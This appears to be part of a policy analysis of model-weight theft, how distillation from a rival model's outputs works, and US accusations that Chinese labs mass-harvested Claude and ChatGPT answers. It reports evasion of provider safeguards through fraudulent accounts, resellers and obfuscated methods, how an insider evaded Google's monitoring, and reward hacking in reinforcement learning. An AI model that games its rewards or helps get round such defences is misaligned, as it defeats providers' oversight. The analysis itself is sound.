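The labs are spending money on security as though the danger were real. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. The companies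 may be responding to incidents they haven't disclosed, but these precautions would also make sense if they had lost nothing and were about to become much more valuable targets.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. They also cite a New York Times report that intelligence officials had "concluded" that she was one. They describe her as a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In their account, Huang resigned and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. The officials' evidence isn't public, and the account is about chip sales and mentions no theft of a model or training methods.

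### What the lack of known cases shows

Reuters has found few known cases of stolen model weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would likely have become known.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model. If such a theft had only a 30% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of public reports should lower the estimate to about 41%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how reasonable people can draw very different conclusions from the same lack of reports.

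The public record is stronger evidence against frequent theft than against a single theft. If there had been ten thefts, each with a 30% chance of becoming public, there would be only about a 3% chance that all ten had stayed hidden. This assumes that each theft could come to light independently, but one well-hidden route into a lab could conceal all of them. Still, one hidden theft is more plausible than a long series of them.

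Google took about 19 months to discover the extent of what Ding had done, and it needed outside help. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time. He had given his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it at the office occasionally, and nobody had compared the badge records with the location of his laptop.

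Google had the data it needed to detect the theft. Its monitoring system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and other software tracked six million uploads and downloads a day. But Ding had copied text into his notes, which removed the labels that the software used to recognise confidential documents. Google found out only when somebody told it about his presentation in Beijing. A professional spy wouldn't have given such a presentation, so the known cases probably involve clumsier thieves than the undetected ones.

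Luck also played a part in the Levandowski case. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, said a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email showing Uber's design. A lab is more likely to notice the theft of weights, because they are far larger than notes or emails.

A lab that noticed a theft might also keep quiet about it. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the press for more than a year. Intelligence agencies that learned of a theft by spying on China would have a strong reason to stay quiet too, to protect their source. Disclosure is somewhat more likely now that Anthropic is a listed company, since American rules require such companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. But the attorney general can allow a delay for national security, and a company can't report a theft it never detects.

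Stolen weights could also show up in the models that Chinese companies release. Many of these models are open-weight, so an American lab can compare a suspicious model's weights with its own. The original developer would easily recognise a relabelled copy, even a fine-tuned one, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. A thief could disguise the copy by rearranging the network or training it much further, but that takes work and may make the model worse. No American lab has publicly reported a match.

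A model's answers can reveal that it is a copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online, and people who tried it soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Miqu was easy to identify because the copy was nearly unchanged and publicly available.

A thief who kept the weights private would leave no such trace. Chinese researchers could study a stolen model, or use it inside a company to write training examples for another one. The new model might resemble the stolen one, but no more than if the company had collected the answers through ordinary accounts. Stolen training methods would be even harder to identify, since a lab might have discovered the same methods by itself.

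The lack of evidence is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt that China's well-known open models are renamed American models. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an intelligence service has quietly carried out a single theft, or that labs have lost many small research secrets.

Anthropic and other American companies accuse Chinese labs of collecting their models' answers on a large scale, which would be an odd thing to spend money on if the labs already had the models' weights. The simplest explanation is that these labs don't have the weights, though an intelligence service might have a stolen model and refuse to share it, or the stolen copy might be out of date.

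## How does one model learn from another's answers?

A company that can't get a rival model's weights can still train its own model on the rival model's answers. This works much better for some skills than for others. A paying customer also gets far less information about the model being copied than the original form of this training, called distillation, required.

### The original method

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They wanted to compress a large, slow network, or a group of networks, into one small and fast enough to serve many users. They trained the small network on the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For example, an image-recognition network might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but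 a much smaller chance of being a carrot. The relative sizes of these probabilities carry a lot of what the large network has learned about which things are alike, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

A network first gives each option a raw score *z*, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the small ones become large enough to affect training. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. If the developer also knows the correct answers, the student can learn from both. Writing *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the quantity that training tries to make small is:

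$$L = \alpha\,T^2\left(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\left(-\log q_{\text{correct}}^{(1)}\right)$$

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second is ordinary training on the right answer, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results by giving it much less weight than the first. Raising the temperature *T* shrinks the first part's effect roughly in proportion to 1/*T*², so multiplying that part by *T*² keeps the balance between the two.

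Researchers tested this kind of learning on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146 after normal training. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected for its tendency to predict 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because the large network's probabilities had shown which other digits looked a bit like a 3.

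### One sampled word or the whole distribution

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, but three words are enough to show the difference. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1. The student starts by giving each word a probability of one third. At a temperature of 1, training pushes each of the student's scores by the target probability minus the student's current probability.

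| | mat | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Student's probability before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Push from the whole distribution | +0.37 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Push if the teacher's sampled word is "mat" | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Push if the teacher's sampled word is "sofa" | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |

If the student sees the teacher's whole distribution, it can learn from a single example that "mat" is the best choice and that "sofa" is better than "roof". The sampled word "mat" gives no information about "sofa" or "roof", and a student trained repeatedly on that one sample would become certain of "mat". Three times in ten, the teacher picks a different word, and the example pushes the student away from the best choice.

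The samples average out to the full distribution, but it would take about 900 of them to estimate the probability of "roof" to within about one percentage point. The teacher could have given that probability directly. In practice, a student hardly ever sees the same long passage twice, so it has to combine what it learns from similar ones.

A paid interface normally returns only the sampled words. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the technical form of distillation isn't possible through these interfaces because they don't expose the right information. Some have offered probabilities, but only for a handful of the most likely tokens. A developer can read all the probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones. What people call distillation from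 Claude or ChatGPT is therefore mostly training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote.

That text can still be very useful. A long, correct solution to a hard problem shows which steps to take and in what order, even though each word is a single sample from the model's probability distribution.

### Four uses for a teacher's outputs

The simplest method is to collect a teacher model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. These datasets have typically held about a million prompts (questions or tasks for the teacher), according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He adds that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part, and the teacher's owner doesn't supply them.

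Examples are more valuable for training when they include the teacher's reasoning trace as well as its answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training with and without traces by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.76% before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. With reasoning traces, it scored between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. The traces added much less on MATH, a harder set, where the student's score rose from 1% to 11% with answers alone and to between 12% and 16% with traces. The starting scores are so low that part of the gain may come from learning to set out a solution properly. Shortened summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than full traces, so hiding the full reasoning limits what a student can learn but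 doesn't prevent it from learning.

A developer can also use a strong model to clean data, by having it find duplicates, errors and junk in text the developer already has. Lambert says most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which the developer uses many of the teacher's tokens to produce a few good ones for training. The training data may contain no sentences written by the teacher, so outsiders would struggle to detect the teacher's role in the finished model.

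The teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that this matters most for tasks that are hard to check. It takes a strong model to judge whether a student has translated a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything, but not to confirm that 1 + 2 = 3.

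Lambert doubts that this helps much, because such graders are messy and the strongest models cost too much to use that way. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes another problem, reward hacking, in which the student finds answers that score well without being right. To avoid this, DeepSeek graded reasoning tasks with automatic checks instead of neural networks. Those checks work for mathematics and code but can't judge the quality of an essay, so a borrowed grader could still be useful for grading essays.

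### Why reinforcement learning limits the shortcut

In reinforcement learning, the student has to produce the text it learns from. In the scheme DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training compares each attempt's score *r* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

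A teacher model's examples help most with problems the student never solves, because the student can't improve at those by trial and error. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions may get the student to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

From that point on, the teacher's answers can't replace the student's attempts. They don't contain the student's own mistakes, and they may rely on steps it would almost never take by itself. Lambert notes that generating the attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning. A company that copies answers still has to do that computing on its own chips, and it also needs the problems and the checking programs. When DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, the run took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total.

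American companies now use more than half their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article also points out that a teacher's answers carry the results of that training. A student that imitates a finished solution skips the thousands of failures that came before it, so the shift to reinforcement learning limits copying less than it might seem to. The student's need to make its own attempts is therefore a bigger obstacle to matching or passing the teacher than to getting fairly close.

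### Early imitations and DeepSeek's comparison

In the best-known sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, including ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the trained models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. In one answer, a trained model copied ChatGPT's format of an overview, list and summary, but the content was completely wrong.

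A bigger base model fixed this, but more ChatGPT data didn't. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task also worked far better than imitating it broadly. A student trained on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. The study is good evidence that a polished style can fool people, but not much evidence about current practice, because its students were weak and its examples were mostly chat, without the long worked solutions that developers now want.

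In January 2025 DeepSeek published a direct comparison between copying a reasoning model and using reinforcement learning with no teacher. Both models started from an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned one on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model, R1, without reinforcement learning. It trained the other with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right on a single attempt. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

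| Test | Student trained on R1's outputs | Student trained by reinforcement learning alone | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The student that copied a teacher beat the one trained without a teacher on every test, and it came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME. For a model this size, imitating a strong reasoner was better and cheaper than learning without one. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond current limits may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

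The result partly overstates the benefit of copying, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and had all of its reasoning, which a customer of an American company usually doesn't have. But DeepSeek also left out the reinforcement learning that a lab that copies would normally add after fine-tuning. Its researchers expected this step to improve the students substantially, so the result also understates what such a lab could gain.

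Smaller students learned less from the same examples. On AIME, a mathematics test, R1's students scored 69.7% with 14 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Even the smallest easily beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. But on the graduate science questions, the smallest student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%, so judging that student by mathematics alone would greatly overestimate its ability.

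Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) used the same family of students to estimate how much computing distillation saves. On the science questions, the students matched models that had needed several times more pretraining computation. On MATH, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. These results differ so much that it is hard to give a single figure. Based on broader but patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly favoured a several-fold saving for general ability.

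### What later students gained and lost

Experiments support the distinction between narrow and broad skills. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five proprietary models scored 10,000 documents for how much attention readers would pay to different parts of the text. A student model with 8 billion weights, trained only on the scores, kept 90% of the five models' combined advantage over a simple baseline, and one with 150 million weights kept 63%. The five models gave graded scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers.

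A student model can also learn some parts of a task much better than others. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a student with fewer than a billion weights to write summaries. The student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher on length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. As in the 2023 study, the form of an answer was much easier to copy than its accuracy.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested whether students learn to solve new problems or just become more reliable on old ones. It used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities correct it. Every student solved more problems on the first try after training. But in all 27 comparisons, the student's new first-try score was lower than the share of problems it could solve at least once in many tries before training. Most of the gain came from problems the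 student could already sometimes solve. These were small models, and a teacher might extend a larger student further, but the finding fits the idea that distillation often draws out ability a student already has.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that called a language model between 3 and 85 times per problem. More calls nearly always improved the teacher, but a student with 1.7 billion weights showed no clear trend. A student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher. Lambert reports that developers of larger open projects had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher was often an unexpected, smaller model.

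Programming agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to train on another model's work. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a student model with 8 billion weights on successful coding sessions by a model with 27 billion. The student solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks, up from 20 before training. If the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish a gain, but it was too small to rule one out. Training on every action in a session did worse than training only on the edits to files, so a company with millions of such sessions would still have to work out which parts to train on.

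Student models can also lose abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning for particular tasks cut general capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. After training on nutrition, one model's rate of recognising questions that weren't about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. These losses came from specialised fine-tuning in general, and a lab training a general assistant would mix in other material to prevent them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to the issue of copying. It found that training on another model's reasoning traces can reduce capability, though the evidence came mainly from one science test.

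Nearly all these students are far smaller than the models that Chinese companies are trying to improve. A large student has more capacity, so it may learn things that a small one can't. It also starts with much more skill, so a small student's jump from 1% to 50% on school arithmetic is almost no help in predicting how much a large one would gain.

### How far a head start carries

Lambert thinks another model's answers mainly supply starting data. He considers them most useful when a lab enters a new field, such as the research physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. Fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers can give the lab's model some initial ability. To get close to the best Chinese models, the lab still has to generate and filter more data, then do extensive reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to matter less as labs do more of this later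 work.

He doesn't dismiss it, though. He estimated that two of the Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, and he thought that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

CNAS argues that the benefits compound throughout training. A student model with better fine-tuning solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones. Its improved outputs can then go into the pretraining data for the next model, which starts from a higher level. Both sides therefore accept that borrowed answers give a lab a better start, but they disagree about how much of that advantage remains at the end.

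Some experimental evidence suggests that fine-tuning data has a lasting effect on later training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on a small Llama model with few problems, unreliable scores, or the majority answer in place of the correct one. The model learned substantially only if it had first been fine-tuned on reasoning traces; fine-tuning on final answers wasn't enough. But the traces don't have to come from an American company, and the biggest gains also needed a lot of extra pretraining.

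When answers are easy to check, a model can learn without a teacher. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any company had a reasoning model on the market. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero, also trained without example solutions at this stage, went from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost level with R1. R1-Zero's answers were harder to read than R1's and mixed languages, and it was worse at programming. The examples R1 received were therefore useful, but most of the mathematical ability came without them.

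A lab that lost access to American models could also get starting data by paying experts to write solutions, using an open-weight model as the teacher, or having its own model answer each question many times and keeping the correct attempts. These options are more expensive, take more computing, or give worse examples. CNAS notes that China's industry for expert-written data is underdeveloped and takes this as a sign that Chinese labs may depend on distillation. It could equally mean that few companies pay experts because Claude is cheaper.

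CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That is a good reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show how much, because a company would make the same choice to save a few weeks as to save a year.

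## What do the accusations against Chinese labs show?

Several Chinese companies very likely collected answers from American models on an enormous scale in 2026. The evidence is much weaker for DeepSeek's R1, the model that started the argument. Nobody has published a measurement of how much any of these companies gained. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because it consists of the American companies' private records and intelligence the government hasn't released.

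### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI also said the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. OpenAI didn't publish the number of accounts or answers involved.

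In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model, according to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. "Unlawful" was a strong word, since Lohn was unsure that any American statute covers the practice. The committee's accusation was also not fully independent of OpenAI's earlier one, because OpenAI had given the committee a statement that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models.

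In a February 2026 memo to the same committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, The News reported. OpenAI also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). The memo is public, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes, but the account records behind it aren't. Most of what OpenAI described was also recent. Attempts to reach its models during 2025 could have helped DeepSeek's later models, but they can't explain R1, which came out in January of that year.

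### Anthropic's counts

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and the model's answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, whose large pools of accounts hid where the requests came from.

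Anthropic named each company with "high confidence" and gave some of its reasons. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. An ordinary business customer might do that too, so the links to individual employees are better evidence. Anthropic said that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own systems.

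Anthropic also wrote that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models," but it didn't publish a test to support this. It competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls on chips, and it used the claim to argue that Chinese progress doesn't mean the controls have failed. Its counts of exchanges may still be accurate, but they can't show how much Chinese progress depends on American models or whether the controls are working.

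The US government joined in the accusations in April. In a memo to federal agencies, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals. In a cable described in TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, the State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies that Anthropic had named two months before.

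Anthropic's second set of figures, in September, was far larger. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is hard to explain as a few thousand individuals using a chatbot.

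Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies this time. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had used the answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's replies, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 requests over ten days. This gave the companies realistic tasks and good answers to train on. It also means that a few people who thought they were judging a Chinese model through its maker's own service were judging Claude. Downloading an open-weight model and running it independently avoids that problem.

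The attributions are probably right about which companies were involved, but less reliable about exactly how many exchanges each one made. Resellers serve many customers at once, and Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the phone maker. Anthropic hasn't explained how it decided which exchanges belonged to which company. But even if nine tenths of the exchanges it assigned to Alibaba belonged to others, the remaining 15 million would still be a very large operation.

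### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be a one-line answer or a long programming task, so the counts are easier to judge as tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in an Interconnects estimate that covered only the February figures. The table applies that assumption to every count Anthropic has published and compares the results with Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
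|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.08–0.19 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.2–0.5 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
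| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6–15 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 12–29 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 76–189 |

Lambert thought in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team. That was reasonable at the time. But Anthropic counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July, so the same reasoning can't rule out a significant effect on DeepSeek's newer models.

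The estimate for Alibaba is so high that it casts doubt on the assumption. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the estimate implies that Alibaba collected a tenth to a quarter of that from one teacher in three months. The most likely explanation is that the estimate counts the same text repeatedly. When a model works through a long programming task, the software usually sends it the whole conversation again at every step, so most of the text in one exchange may have been in the previous one. If each exchange contained only 1,000 new tokens, Alibaba would have collected 151 billion, which is still more than seven times the Olmo 3 set.

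Many exchanges also don't produce a training example. Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, and Anthropic says most of them were used to clean up answers that Zhipu had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. This unauthorised use may be very useful, but it is closer to employing Claude as a programmer than to copying it. Some of the forwarded customer requests may not have produced training examples either, since Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of them.

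On the other hand, the table leaves out everything that Anthropic didn't detect, everything collected from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and any material obtained second-hand. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations with those models.

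The real total could therefore be well above or well below these estimates, and either way it doesn't measure how much the labs benefited. Lambert called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". A million answers on subjects the student model has already mastered could help it less than a few thousand on something it can't do.

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. This is the most relevant evidence anyone has mentioned, but Anthropic hasn't published the size of the student model, the amount of data or the scores before and after. Without the scores, nobody else can tell whether "significant" means two points on a benchmark or twenty. Anthropic may not want to publish a guide to copying Claude, but it could release the scores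 without the method.

### Is distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work?

The strongest official claim came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development rather than just a supplement.

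The agencies infer that copied answers are the core of the companies' business from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the answers, but a company can badly want something that isn't the core of its business. To support their claim, the agencies would have to compare the answers with the other ingredients, such as the computing spent on pretraining, the company's own reinforcement learning and the data it bought or wrote. They make no such comparison in their case against the six companies.

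The agencies' measure of scale, "billions of tokens", is also too vague to support their conclusion, because it could describe a modest experiment or a vast operation. If it means 20 billion, six companies together took about as much in nearly two years as one open research project used to fine-tune one model. The agencies surely meant more than that, and Anthropic's figures, published the same week, imply hundreds of billions at least.

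The agencies also list the American models that each company allegedly used as teachers. They say that DeepSeek used the models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Before the first R1 (January 2025)? | Before the updated R1 (late May 2025)? |
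|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Only by days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

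The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never sold models under exactly those names, and the agencies may have meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The agencies may be using "R1 and V3" to mean the whole series, which would explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 by the end of the year. In that case, Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews could have helped with the May update of R1, and all the listed models came out in time for V3.2. But GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period in which the agencies say DeepSeek used them, so either the period or the list is wrong.

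The explanation also weakens the charge that people care about most, that R1 learned to reason from an American reasoning model. R1 shook the industry in January 2025, and an update four months later can't have caused that. Of the teacher models the agencies name, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available by then, and neither produces the long reasoning traces that R1 became famous for. The obvious teacher would have been OpenAI's o1, which was already available but isn't on the list. The agencies do say that DeepSeek was collecting material for R1 from late 2024, and it may well have used GPT-4o to write or check ordinary examples, but their list doesn't support the charge about reasoning.

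Other entries suggest that the agencies put the lists together loosely. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google product. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model. MiniMax allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro for its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so again the claim only makes sense for a later version. The agencies seem to have listed the American models each company had been using for any purpose, then attached a Chinese product name.

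The agencies make a more precise claim about Moonshot, that it extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, which came out within days of the advisory, gives this little support. Only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That could be Moonshot's case, but the traffic Anthropic describes in Moonshot's case went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. Anthropic mentions Fable in its account of Zhipu, which tried to use the model to improve its cyber skills and gave up.

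Other parts of the advisory fit the company records better. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic also names Zhipu, the same Claude model and about the same month, but this may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

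The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of distilled data. They are right that the figure isn't the cost of developing the model, as DeepSeek said when it published the number. It covers the computing for V3's official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The agencies don't estimate what the distilled data was worth, so their criticism doesn't establish how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from distillation.

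The advisory is a warning to security teams, and it may rest on intelligence that the agencies couldn't publish. Some details, such as MiniMax's use of Claude for internal software work, suggest that the agencies knew more than the volume of traffic, so their account of who did what deserves some trust. Their "critical core" claim deserves less, because the reasons they give for it aren't good enough.

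### What the House report adds

The claim about extracted capabilities that opened this discussion comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. Their seven-month investigation was mainly about how American companies use Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which could explain why they had chosen a Chinese model but had no way of knowing how its developer had trained it.

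The chairmen's foreword cites "federal investigations" for the claim about copying, and the chairmen list the September advisory among the research they drew on. They also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence, but the public sources overlap heavily. The companies reported to the agencies and to Congress, and the committees then cited the agencies, so the four official accusations are much weaker evidence than four separate discoveries would be.

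The committees' wording also varies. According to the finding's title, "much of" China's apparent progress rests on American capabilities, but Yeni Safak summarises the allegation as some Chinese developers having accelerated their progress by unauthorised distillation. The second version is much easier to defend, because it could be true even if a lab that copied would have reached the same point a few months later without copying.

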